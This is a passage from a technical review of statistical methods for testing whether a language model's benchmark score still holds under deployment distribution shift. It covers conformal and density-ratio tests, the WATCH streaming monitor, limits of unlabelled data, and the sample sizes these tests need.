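If the inputs have the same distribution in both samples, g is 1 everywhere and the tester does not have to estimate it. The false-alarm rate is then close to 5% for large K even if the estimate of V is poor, although a poor estimate reduces the test's power.

If the inputs differ, Hu and Lei's guarantee has three conditions. Every kind of input in either distribution must also occur in the other. Both g and 1/g must have a finite mean square, which limits how much a few extreme weights can dominate. As the samples grow, the error in the estimated g must shrink faster than 1/√K. Under these conditions, T approaches a standard normal distribution when the null hypothesis is true. If the estimate of V is also accurate and m is large enough, the power against any fixed change approaches 100%. No test of this null hypothesis has useful power without some conditions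 of this kind.

The condition on the error matters most in practice. Suppose that errors in g lower the mean of U by 0.02, although the outcomes haven't changed. With K = 100, this error adds 0.7 to T and raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 17%. With K = 1,000, it adds 2.2 and raises the rate to 71%. When the density ratio is flawed, testing more examples increases false alarms unless the ratio improves too.

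This happens in Hu and Lei's simulations. They generated outcomes from five numerical features, shifted the average of four of them in deployment, and ran each setting 1,000 times. They tried several classifiers, including logistic regression, which has the correct form for these data, and random forests, which average many decision trees. The table gives results for their simplest simulation with batches of 50.

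| Labelled deployment examples | False alarms, logistic regression | False alarms, random forest | False alarms, random forest for V but true g | Changes detected, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.4% | 21.5% | 3.9% | 75.0% |
| 500 | 6.5% | 41.7% | 5.5% | 97.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 69.0% | 4.7% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 5.7% | 100% | 5.6% | 100% |

With 5,000 labels, the random-forest version raised an alarm every time, although only the inputs had changed. The weights were at fault, since the false alarms disappeared when the researchers supplied the true g. The forest's weights became more accurate with more data, but too slowly. A small neural network kept false alarms between 4% and 8% in the same simulation.

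These conditions were favourable because Hu and Lei removed examples with density ratios above 100 or below 1/100 to keep the estimates stable, and they knew which classifier had the correct form, which nobody knows with real traffic. They suggest using the classifier's error rate on held-out examples to judge whether to trust g. This can help to choose between two classifiers on the same data, but the error rate by itself is weak evidence of how accurate the estimate of g is. If the two samples have the same distribution, the error rate is 50% even when the estimate is perfect.

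On the airfoil data, the test result depended heavily on the choice of classifier. Hu and Lei put most of the measurements with high air speeds into one sample and most of the others into the other sample, then removed air speed from the features. With logistic regression, the median p-value was 0.003 or lower. With a neural network, it was between 0.29 and 0.50, depending on the batch size. They trusted the neural network, which had the lower error rate. But faster air makes more noise, so with speed removed, the distribution of noise given the other four features may well have differed between the samples, in which case a rejection would have been correct. An embedding that leaves out something relevant to the grade can cause a rejection in the same way.

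### Reducing the effect of errors in the density ratio

Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, change the statistic so that errors in g affect it less. They start by pairing every evaluation example with every deployment example and computing the weighted share of pairs in which the evaluation example has the lower V. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of this share is 1/2, but any error in g directly affects it.

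Their correction uses another function, α(x), which is the probability that an evaluation example with input x has a lower V than a randomly chosen deployment example. The tester can estimate it by regression. For an evaluation example i with input xᵢ and a deployment example j with input zⱼ, the corrected statistic averages

g(xᵢ) · 1[Vᵢ < Vⱼ] + α(zⱼ) − g(xᵢ) · α(xᵢ),

where 1[Vᵢ < Vⱼ] is 1 if the evaluation example has the lower V and 0 otherwise. With the true g, the last two terms cancel on average, because reweighting the evaluation inputs by g reproduces the deployment inputs. With an estimated g, the cancellation removes most of the error. The bias that remains is the average, over evaluation inputs, of

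(error in g) × (error in α), up to its sign.

If the typical errors are 0.2 and 0.1, the bias is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and it is zero if either estimate is exactly right. It is therefore enough for each error to shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), rather than n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size. At n = 10,000, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Flexible machine-learning methods can often achieve the slower rate.

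In simulations with five features, the uncorrected test was too cautious. Its false-alarm rate was 1% to 2%, and with n = 250 it detected 32% of changes, compared with 64% for the corrected test. With 500 features, most of them irrelevant, the uncorrected test raised false alarms in 61% of runs at n = 250 and 25% at n = 2,000. The correction reduced these rates to 15% and 7.6%, still above 5%. Each run used another 2n examples from each population to estimate V, so even the smallest runs needed 750 labelled deployment examples.

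Even with the correction, the result still depended on the tester's choice of method. When Chen and Lei split the airfoil data by air speed, the p-value was 0 with logistic regression and 1 with a combination of more flexible methods.

Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests with connections to distributional shifts*, adapt the permutation test instead. An ordinary permutation test treats every split of the examples into two groups as equally likely, which would be wrong here because the null hypothesis allows the inputs to differ. Bordino and Berrett make the probability of a split proportional to the product of the density ratios of the examples in the deployment group. With the five examples in the table above and one place in the deployment group, the probabilities of filling that place are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the same as the conformal weights. Their statistic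 is a version of maximum mean discrepancy that allows for the density ratio, computed on inputs and outcomes together.

If the tester knows g, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any sample size. With an estimated g, the rate exceeds 5% by at most the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) between the distribution of the deployment test sample and the one that the estimate implies. This worst-case bound can grow with the number of deployment examples in the test, so in theory testers should use much more data to estimate g than to run the test. Bordino and Berrett used an 80/20 split in their comparison on real data.

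That comparison used records of more than 53,000 diamonds, with price as the outcome and six measurements of weight and shape as the input. The researchers shifted the inputs by varying how often they sampled diamonds with particular measurements. To simulate a concept shift, they also made high prices rarer in one sample. The table shows the range of false-alarm rates across sample sizes from 200 to 2,000, and the share of real changes detected at three of those sizes. Kernel logistic regression is a more flexible form of logistic regression.

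| Test | False alarms, logistic regression | False alarms, kernel logistic | Detected, n = 200 (kernel) | n = 800 | n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 6–11% | 4–7% | 31% | 75% | 97% |
| Debiased conformal | 3–4% | 2–3% | 24% | 69% | 97% |
| Density-ratio permutation | 4–9% | 3–6% | 13% | 38% | 67% |

Both conformal tests detected more changes than Bordino and Berrett's test at every sample size, although Bordino and Berrett call its power competitive. The original conformal test detected the most changes with kernel logistic regression, but it raised too many false alarms with plain logistic regression. The debiased version was the safest choice here because its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% and it lost little power in the larger samples.

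The airfoil and diamond datasets have only five or six numerical features, whereas text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Density-ratio estimates can fail completely on such embeddings.

### Comparing the reweighted score with the real one

A simpler check is to reweight the evaluation results and see whether they match the labelled deployment results. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, turns this into a weighted Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Give every example a score S, which may depend on both the input and the outcome. For each value t, compute the weighted share of evaluation examples with S ≤ t and the plain share of deployment examples with S ≤ t. With m evaluation and n deployment examples, the statistic is

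√(mn / (m + n)) × (largest gap between the two shares).

If S is the grade, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, the largest gap is the difference between the reweighted benchmark score and the accuracy on the labelled deployment sample. Apart from sampling error, that gap is zero in deployment B, ten points in C and six in D. The test therefore checks the same number that an evaluator would report after reweighting.

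The threshold depends on the weights, so the tester estimates it with a bootstrap, multiplying each example's contribution by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, recomputing the gap, and repeating this many times. With 1,000 graded benchmark answers and 200 labelled deployment answers, the statistic in deployment C would be about 1.3, above the 5% threshold of about 0.9. When labelled deployment answers are much scarcer than benchmark answers, the test's power depends mostly on the number of labelled deployment answers. The theory also requires the density ratio to have a finite mean square.

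The null hypothesis is that the density ratio is correct and the outcomes given the input have not changed. As Pournaderi points out, rejecting it means that at least one of these premises is false, while failing to reject it confirms neither. Suppose that the mix stays at half coding and half writing, but accuracy on coding falls from 90% to 80% and accuracy on writing rises from 70% to 80%. The average is still 80%, so a test on grades alone would not detect the change. Hu and Lei's test could, because it compares outcomes at each kind of input. An evaluator who cares only about the current average can ignore such a change, but it will matter if the mix changes. If coding rose to 80% of traffic, for example, the reweighted benchmark score would be 86%, but the true accuracy would still be 80%.

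### Monitoring a stream

These tests use a fixed set of examples, so false alarms accumulate if a team keeps repeating them. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks examples one at a time for as long as the system runs and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The method needs an outcome for each example it checks.

WATCH gives each example a score that is high when the monitored model's prediction is far from the outcome. The p-value of a new example is the weighted share of reference examples whose scores are at least as high, with ties broken at random, so a p-value of 0.1 means that about a tenth of the reference examples, by weight, had errors at least that large. Under the null hypothesis, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

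The method then treats the p-values as a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each p-value p, chooses ε to be −1, 0 or 1. The bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + ε(p − 0.5).

Choosing ε = −1 is a bet on small p-values. With this choice, p = 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Five p-values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 would turn a starting wealth of 1 into 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.45 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 2.85. If the p-values are uniform, the average multiplier is 1 for every choice of ε, so no strategy based on past p-values makes money on average. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth a test martingale because it is never negative and, under the null hypothesis, its expected next value equals its current value. Lasting growth is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. WATCH spreads the wealth over all three bets and moves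 it between them by a fixed rule.

Ville's inequality gives the alarm threshold. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. For example, a gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game and stops on reaching 100 has an expected wealth of at most 1, so the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would be enough to set off the alarm.

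WATCH begins with equal weights. Alongside the main martingale, it runs a second one that uses only the inputs and grows when new inputs lie unusually far from, or unusually close to, earlier ones. When this input martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH starts estimating the density ratio and weighting the main p-values with it. This is meant to avoid alarms about input shifts that weighting can correct.

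In one experiment, Prinster and colleagues took 3,000 records from a US survey of medical spending and changed the mix of people after the 500th record. The prediction intervals still contained at least the intended 90% of outcomes. An ordinary, unweighted conformal martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. In another experiment, they brightened photographs, increasing both the share they changed and the amount of brightening. WATCH stayed below its threshold for the milder changes and raised an alarm for the most severe.

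They also simulated concept shifts in three datasets and counted how many examples each method needed to detect them, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%. One of the methods, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the true outcome.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary conformal martingale | Tracking interval misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
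| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast as tracking the misses. It was no faster than the ordinary martingale, and its advantage over that method is that it avoids some alarms. Much of its speed advantage over tracking the misses disappears under a weaker guarantee, that false alarms are at least 20,000 examples apart on average. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 examples, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for tracking the misses.

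The guarantee assumes independent examples. The current version of the paper also corrects its general theorem, which covers some kinds of dependence. The theorem now allows a new example to depend on which examples came before it, but not on their order. Independent examples meet this condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments. Messages in a conversation often do not, because each one responds to the one before, so a chatbot monitor would do better to sample one message per conversation.

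Interpreting an alarm is harder. Once WATCH starts weighting examples, its null hypothesis, like Pournaderi's, is that the outcomes given the input haven't changed and the estimated density ratio is correct. Suppose that writing requests become more common and the estimated ratio for them is too low. Large errors will then occur more often than the weights imply, so the p-values will be too small and the wealth will grow. The same thing happens if the ratio is right but the model has become worse at writing, so the main martingale can't distinguish concept shift from a bad density ratio.

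Prinster and colleagues use the input martingale to distinguish concept shift from a shift in the inputs that is too extreme for the weights to correct. They diagnose concept shift if only the main martingale raises an alarm, and extreme input shift if both do. This worked in their experiments, each of which contained one kind of shift. It would fail in deployment D, where the inputs and the outcomes both change, because both martingales would raise an alarm and the tester would attribute the alarms to the inputs alone.

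The absence of an alarm also doesn't show that the benchmark score still holds. WATCH adapts to a shift by adjusting the error margins so that they still contain the outcome as often as intended, but this does not restore the model's accuracy. In deployment B, with a well-estimated density ratio, WATCH would be unlikely to raise an alarm, even though the score has fallen from 80% to 74%.

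## What cannot be learned without graded deployment outputs

Conformal tests need labels, which are expensive. Unlabelled traffic costs almost nothing, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that it can replace labels only if the tester makes assumptions about how deployment differs from the evaluation.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

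Unlimited graded benchmark answers would give a tester P(x) and a_P(x) exactly, and unlimited unlabelled traffic would give Q(x) exactly. The deployment score also depends on a_Q, and the tester would still have no data on that.

The following two worlds have the same benchmark results and the same deployment inputs. Half of the benchmark requests are coding and half are writing, and the model passes 90% of the coding requests and 70% of the writing requests. In deployment, 40% of requests are coding.

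| World | What stays the same in deployment | Correct on coding / writing | Deployment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pass rate for each kind of request | 90% / 70% | 78% |
| 2 | The mix of requests among correct answers and among incorrect answers | 67.5% / 35% | 48% |

World 1 is an example of covariate shift, and World 2 is an example of label shift. Coding requests account for 56.25% of the correct answers on the benchmark and 25% of the incorrect ones. If both percentages hold in deployment, coding can make up 40% of the traffic only if 48% of the answers are correct, because 0.48 × 56.25% + 0.52 × 25% = 40%. Label shift is a natural assumption when the outcome produces the input. For example, a flu epidemic brings in more patients with coughs without changing how often flu causes a cough. Label shift is a less natural assumption for a language model's grades, but it is consistent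 with the data.

Garg and colleagues make the same point with inputs drawn from two bell curves. The tester's data are identical under covariate shift and label shift, so a method that correctly estimates a classifier's error in the first case will be wrong in the second.

Their general result applies when the tester assumes nothing about the classifier. Evaluation data and deployment inputs then determine the deployment accuracy if and only if the tester's assumptions leave just one possible distribution of outcomes given the input. So no method of estimating accuracy without labels works for every kind of shift, and they acknowledge that this includes their own method, which uses the model's confidence. In their setting, the outcome Y is the correct class of an input, but the argument applies equally to grades.

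Someone who wants the score of one model needs slightly less, because only the average matters. In deployment D, the benchmark score was still right even though the pass rate on coding had fallen, but a tester without labels would have no reason to expect such a coincidence.

Weaker assumptions give a range of possible scores. If the tester assumes that no pass rate has changed by more than five points, the score in the example must lie between 73% and 83%. With no assumption, it can be anything from 0% to 100%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods for estimating performance without labels assume no change in pass rates.

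*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) proposes a way to choose the limit when applying effects estimated in one population to another. It uses the observable size of the input shift to bound or predict the size of the unseen change in outcomes, and reports that the relationship between the two was stable across contexts. That relationship was found in past data and may not hold for a new deployment. In deployment C the inputs have not changed, so a bound proportional to the input shift would allow no change in pass rates, but the score fell by ten points.

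### More traffic does not help

More unlabelled traffic improves the estimate of Q, but Q is the same in both worlds. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this limits a classifier that returns a set of plausible classes when it is unsure. In the paper, the set must include the true class at a fixed rate, such as 90%, separately for every class.

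A program might sort messages into categories, one of which is "threat", and easily detect blunt threats but rate "threat" as implausible for sarcastic messages. Two worlds could have the same messages, with none of the sarcastic ones being threats in the first world and many being threats in the second. A rule that uses only unlabelled messages to choose a set of possible categories for each message must behave the same way in both. To catch 90% of threats in the second world, it has to include "threat" in the sets for many sarcastic messages, which only makes the sets less useful in the first. Han and colleagues prove that this problem remains however many unlabelled messages the tester collects, even if the rule makes random choices. Labels from deployment remove the problem, and assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift can too.

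The same reasoning applies to anything computed from the inputs. If the system hasn't changed, its answers and its confidence have the same distribution in both worlds. The verdicts of an automatic grader that sees only the request and the answer do too, so they are informative only if the tester assumes that the grader is about as reliable on deployment traffic as on the benchmark. A user's complaint, however, can depend on whether the answer was right, which makes it a noisy label.

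### Why labels are not always enough

Labels make it easy to estimate the deployment score, but testing whether a_P(x) = a_Q(x) for every input x is much harder. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves a limit on such tests when inputs vary continuously, as embeddings do. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate to 5% for every pair of distributions that satisfies conditional invariance, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any given violation, regardless of the sample size or the size of the change. Raising an alarm at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data, would work as well. Ordinary two-sample tests don't have this limit, since a permutation test controls false alarms for every distribution and still detects many differences.

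The theorem builds on *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019). Conditional independence here means that once the input is known, the grade does not depend on whether the example came from the evaluation or from deployment. Lee and colleagues state their theorem for continuous outcomes, but Shah and Peters note that theirs also covers discrete outcomes, such as right and wrong.

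Deployment C shows why the problem is hard. The model gets 50% of writing requests right there, compared with 70% in the evaluation. In a different, hypothetical deployment, some writing requests carry a mark too small for anyone to notice. The model always fails on marked requests and always succeeds on unmarked ones, in both the evaluation and deployment. If 30% of writing requests in the evaluation and 50% in deployment have the mark, the pass rates are again 70% in the evaluation and 50% in deployment. But the pass rate for each exact input is the same in both places, so only the inputs have shifted and the null hypothesis is true. A tester who doesn't know about the mark can't distinguish this deployment from C, so a test that reliably raises an alarm in C will also raise a false alarm here. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues,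 2025) gives an example in which the mark is the thirtieth decimal place of a number.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) turns this idea into a short proof for conditional independence:

1. Draw a pool of a billion examples from the situation the test is supposed to detect, and record the input, grade and origin of each.
2. Treat the pool as the whole population. No two inputs are identical, so each input has exactly one grade and one origin, and the null hypothesis is trivially true.
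3. A valid test must therefore raise an alarm on at most 5% of samples drawn from the pool.
4. A sample of 1,000 from the pool differs from 1,000 fresh examples only if it contains the same example twice. The probability of this is at most (1,000 × 999) / (2 × 1 billion), or 0.05%.
5. The power on fresh examples is therefore at most 5.05%, and a larger pool brings the limit as close to 5% as desired.

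Each input in the pool comes from only one of the two samples, but the problem isn't hard because of a lack of overlap. Lee and colleagues assume throughout that both samples cover the same range of inputs.

Hidden marks do not explain most failures in practice, as He and colleagues point out. They studied a widely used kernel test of conditional independence and traced its false alarms to errors in estimating how each variable depends on the one held fixed. If the tester knew those relationships exactly, the test would keep to its intended false-alarm rate and, with enough data, detect any fixed change. In Hu and Lei's simulations, errors in the estimated density ratio similarly caused the false alarms.

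### Assumptions that make a test possible

A useful test therefore has to give up its guarantee for some distributions. Testers can do this in several ways.

If X is only the kind of request, the tester can compare benchmark and deployment grades separately for coding and for writing. To set the threshold, the tester shuffles which examples are labeled benchmark and which deployment within each kind. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this test is valid for any distribution, but it needs several examples with the same input. If every prompt is unique, there is nothing to shuffle and the test never detects a difference.

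Prompts are text, so they are not strictly continuous, but this helps very little. One of the textbook's exercises is to prove that, for inputs with a finite number of possible values, power is at most 5% plus the probability that any two sampled inputs coincide. Some prompts, such as "hello", recur, but long ones rarely do. A tester can group prompts into categories, but the test then compares pass rates by category rather than by prompt. If the writing requests become harder, the pass rate for writing will fall and the test may raise an alarm, even if the pass rate for each prompt is unchanged.

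**Smoothness.** The tester may assume that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions, and shuffle among inputs that fall into the same small bin. Let L be the most that the distribution can change per unit of distance, measured by a standard scale called the Hellinger distance. Let h be the width of the widest bin and n the number of examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is at most

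5% + L · h · √(2n).

Keeping the second term to one percentage point with n = 1,000 and L = 1 requires bins no wider than 0.00022. A single feature that runs from 0 to 1 then needs about 4,500 bins, and two such features need about 40 million. If 1,000 examples were spread evenly over those 40 million bins, the chance that any two shared one would be only about 1%. This is a worst-case bound, and wider bins may work in practice, but embeddings have hundreds of coordinates rather than two. The assumption is also doubtful for text, as Siska and colleagues' results on ANLI suggest.

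**Accurate prediction.** Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on predictions from two regressions. One predicts each example's grade from its input, and the other predicts its origin from the same input, coded as 1 for deployment and 0 for the evaluation. The tester multiplies the two prediction errors for each example and averages the products. Under conditional invariance, the average should be close to zero. In deployment C, with samples of equal size and perfect regressions, it would be −0.025, because deployment answers to writing requests fail more often than the grade regression predicts. The test's threshold is reliable if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so neither regression has to be especially accurate.

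Like Pournaderi's test on grades alone, this one can miss changes that cancel out. Lee and colleagues show how to apply this or any other test of conditional independence to two samples of fixed size by leaving out a small random part of the data.

Bordino and Berrett's exact guarantee assumes a **known density ratio**. A team knows the ratio if it controlled the sampling, for example by building its graded set from January's logs and including coding requests at twice their normal rate. It doesn't know the ratio for June's traffic, because users decided what to send.

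A team can also run the benchmark questions through the deployed system and grade the answers. Every input then appears in both samples, so the density ratio is 1. This would show whether the system still performs on those questions as it did in the evaluation, but not how well it handles other requests.

### Does conditional invariance hold for a language model?

For language models, the answer depends on what the tester includes in X. The claims below rest on reasoning from the definitions, not on experiments, except where a study is named.

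If X is the entire context, and the weights, sampling settings and grader are frozen, conditional invariance holds almost by construction. The same context then has the same distribution of grades whether it came from a user or a benchmark, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Conditional invariance is less secure for the employment model that Cai and colleagues describe, because whether a person has a job depends on many things that the model's input doesn't record.

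But testers can do little with an X this detailed, because a benchmark is a fixed list of questions and hardly any deployment context matches one of them word for word. To calculate useful weights, the tester has to reduce X to an embedding or a few categories, and then conditional invariance is no longer guaranteed. The table shows which condition can fail under each definition of X.

| Change between evaluation and deployment | X is the entire context | X is an embedding of the user's message |
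|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, or different tool results | Overlap | Conditional invariance |
| The model saw the benchmark questions in training, but not the users' similar ones | Overlap | Conditional invariance |
| Updated weights or different sampling settings | Conditional invariance | Conditional invariance |
| The correct answer has changed over time | Conditional invariance, or overlap if the context includes the date | Conditional invariance |
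| Users need something different but use the same words | Conditional invariance | Conditional invariance |
| Users send a kind of request that the benchmark lacks | Overlap | Overlap, although the embedding may hide it |

For example, suppose a company evaluates a model without a system prompt and then deploys it with the instruction "Answer in two sentences". The benchmark score no longer applies, and reweighting can't correct it. If X includes the system prompt, none of the deployment inputs appeared in the evaluation, so there are no results to reweight. If X leaves it out, the inputs may look the same, but the pass rate on questions that need long answers will fall.

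In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) studied what happens when the representation of a text leaves out something relevant. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems, as the evaluation set and two altered versions of it as the deployment data. One version changes surface details, such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the problems. They expected OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to have seen the original problems in training but not the altered ones.

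Researchers estimated GPT-4.1's performance on two altered versions of a set of problems, using its results on the originals and the unlabelled text of the altered ones. They combined reweighting with a prediction of the model's loss. The estimates were too optimistic for both versions, especially the one with altered logic. Most of the text representations they tried showed almost perfect overlap between that version and the original, so reweighting could hardly correct for the change. GPT-4.1's own representation showed a much larger difference.

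Lin and colleagues also give a limit on the error:

|error| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The tester can use the available data to estimate σ, the typical error when predicting the model's loss from the representation, and ν, the root mean square of the density ratio. The other three factors describe how much the omitted information would improve the prediction of the loss (C_Y), how much it would add to the density ratio (C_D) and how closely those two effects are related (ρ). For instance, if σ is 0.4, ν is 1.1 and the product of the other three is 0.1, an accuracy estimate could be off by up to 4.4 points.

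A tester cannot estimate those three factors from unlabelled data. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by removing some known features and measuring the effect. The resulting worst case assumes that the omitted information matters about as much as the removed features, but it may matter more. With deployment labels, the tester can instead calculate how large the product of the three factors must be to explain the observed error.

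The relevant information may also be missing from the text, such as the characteristics of the people who write or label it, which Lin and colleagues mention. If a lawyer and a tenant both ask a model to "explain this contract", an answer full of legal terms may help the lawyer but not the tenant. If the benchmark's graders judged answers as a lawyer would and most users are tenants, the pass rate for the same message will be lower in deployment, and no embedding of the message can correct for this.

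### Requests that the benchmark lacks

If an input never occurs in the evaluation, it has no earlier pass rate to compare with its pass rate in deployment. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measures of concept shift are then undefined, because the evaluation distribution places no restriction on outcomes for inputs it doesn't contain. The benchmark may therefore fail to predict a model's deployment score even when the model hasn't changed.

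Suppose 10% of the traffic is in a language the benchmark doesn't include, and the reweighted score of 80% is correct for the rest. The overall score could then be anywhere from 72%, if the model fails on every request in that language, to 82%, if it succeeds on all of them. This range is always as wide as the share of traffic the benchmark doesn't cover, and only labels for those requests or an assumption about them can narrow it.

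Unlabelled traffic is more useful for detecting new kinds of request than for detecting concept shift, because a tester can see when requests arrive in a new language. Some new kinds of request are harder to spot. A question about a recently released programming library may have nearly the same embedding as a question about an older library.

Chen and Xia propose a substitute measure that works when evaluation and deployment inputs don't overlap. They match deployment inputs with nearby evaluation inputs using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, and compare the outcomes of the matched inputs. The measure needs labels for both sets of inputs. They also derive a bound on deployment error from it, which assumes that the model's output changes gradually as the input changes. If a small change of wording can turn a correct answer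 into an incorrect one, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

### How often the condition fails in real tables

Most evidence about how often conditional invariance fails comes from tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets using 86,000 model configurations and found that the most common kind was a change in the outcomes given the features. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 pairs of places in three datasets, attributes such changes to missing variables and hidden common causes. It contrasts tables with images, where input shifts are more common because people tend to label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from.

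*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) reports that reweighting helped little in three healthcare datasets. One model predicted whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and the researchers split the patients by whether they had arrived through the emergency room. Another predicted hospitalization for COVID-19 before and after the Omicron variant appeared. The third predicted hospital expenses for patients who had died in hospital and patients who had not. Weighting the data to correct for input shift recovered at most 15% of the performance lost between the two groups, and often made little difference or made the model worse. Weighting for label shift recovered less than 25% on average.

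By contrast, small corrections that used less than a third of the features, learned from labelled examples in the new group, recovered 90% of the loss. This suggests that most of the loss came from a change in how the features related to the outcome. If the new cases had only been harder to predict, no correction could have recovered so much.

The 15% figure is not an estimate of how reweighting usually performs. Lyu and colleagues chose the splits because they expected concept shift, and they think the samples were probably too small for the weighting to work well. They were also trying to repair a model, not predict its score. If a model does worse in a new place only because the cases there are harder, reweighting can correctly predict the lower score but can't raise it. Lyu and colleagues also found a correction for each of 87 further cases in which income models trained in one US state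 did worse in another. They selected these cases because performance had fallen, so the number doesn't show how often conditional invariance fails.

These rates do not carry over directly to language models. A table may leave out most of what determines a person's income, while a language model's entire context contains everything the model uses to produce its answer. But a tester who reduces that context to an embedding has much the same problem as someone with a table, because the embedding may leave out information that affects the answer.

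## How many examples the tests need

Even when its assumptions hold, a test can give misleading results if the sample is too small or too large. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for one-sided tests with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, meaning they miss one real difference in five.

### Too few inputs and too many

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the power of the classifier test. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε and the tester holds out n inputs, the power is approximately

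Φ[(ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and 0.82 is half of 1.645, the usual 5% threshold. For small ε, 80% power requires about 1.55/ε² held-out inputs.

The table applies this to the coding-and-writing benchmark, which is half writing and has a score of 80%, with unchanged pass rates in deployment.

| Classifier's true accuracy | Held-out inputs needed | Writing share in deployment | Deployment score |
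|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 155 | 70% | 76% |
| 52% | 3,900 | 54% | 79.2% |
| 50.12% | 1,000,000 | 50.25% | 79.95% |

With a million held-out inputs, the test will usually flag a change that lowers the score by 0.05 points. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes that an MMD test with enough data will also flag any difference its kernel can detect.

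These figures leave out the data used to train the classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find complicated differences that a simple one misses, but that it needs more training data, which leaves fewer inputs for the test.

### The effect of dimension

An embedding may have a thousand coordinates, and a shift may affect only a few of them. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) dispute the belief that tests such as MMD work well in high dimensions. They attribute this belief partly to how researchers had set up their simulations.

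Suppose two bell-shaped distributions differ by one standard deviation in their first coordinate. If a researcher adds more coordinates and each of them also differs by one standard deviation, each one adds evidence and the difference becomes easier to detect. Gretton and colleagues used this set-up in one experiment and found that power fell only slowly with dimension.

Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant instead. The KL divergence is the average log density ratio over inputs from one of the distributions, and it measures how much evidence a typical input provides. In the example, keeping it constant means the new coordinates have the same distribution in both samples and add only noise.

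With d coordinates, a difference in means of length δ, a standard deviation of σ in each coordinate and the usual choice of kernel width, they calculate that

MMD² ≈ δ² / [e · σ² · (d + 2)], where e ≈ 2.718.

For a difference of one standard deviation, this is 0.0036 with 100 coordinates and 0.00037 with 1,000, although the KL divergence is 0.5 in both cases. In the researchers' simulations, power fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried. The calculations and simulations cover a few families of distributions, and the researchers say these results do not completely settle the question.

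Later proofs made the result more precise. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that, for differences in means, kernel tests have the same large-sample power as a test designed only for means, and that both are optimal when the coordinates are uncorrelated. In that case, a different test would not avoid the loss of power, because it comes from the difficulty of the problem. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) shows that the accuracy of a simple linear classifier also detects differences in means at the best possible rate, but needs more data by a constant factor.

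Differences that leave the means unchanged are harder to detect. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) analyzes MMD as the sample size N and the number of coordinates p grow together. If N grows more slowly than √p, MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. If N grows more slowly than p^(3/2), it mainly detects differences in the means and covariances. Detecting subtler differences requires N to grow still faster. For p = 1,000, √p is about 32 and p^(3/2) is about 32,000. These are growth rates, not cut-offs, but they suggest that a test on a few thousand prompts may detect little beyond differences in means and covariances. The theory excludes data in which all the coordinates are strongly correlated, which may limit how well it describes text.

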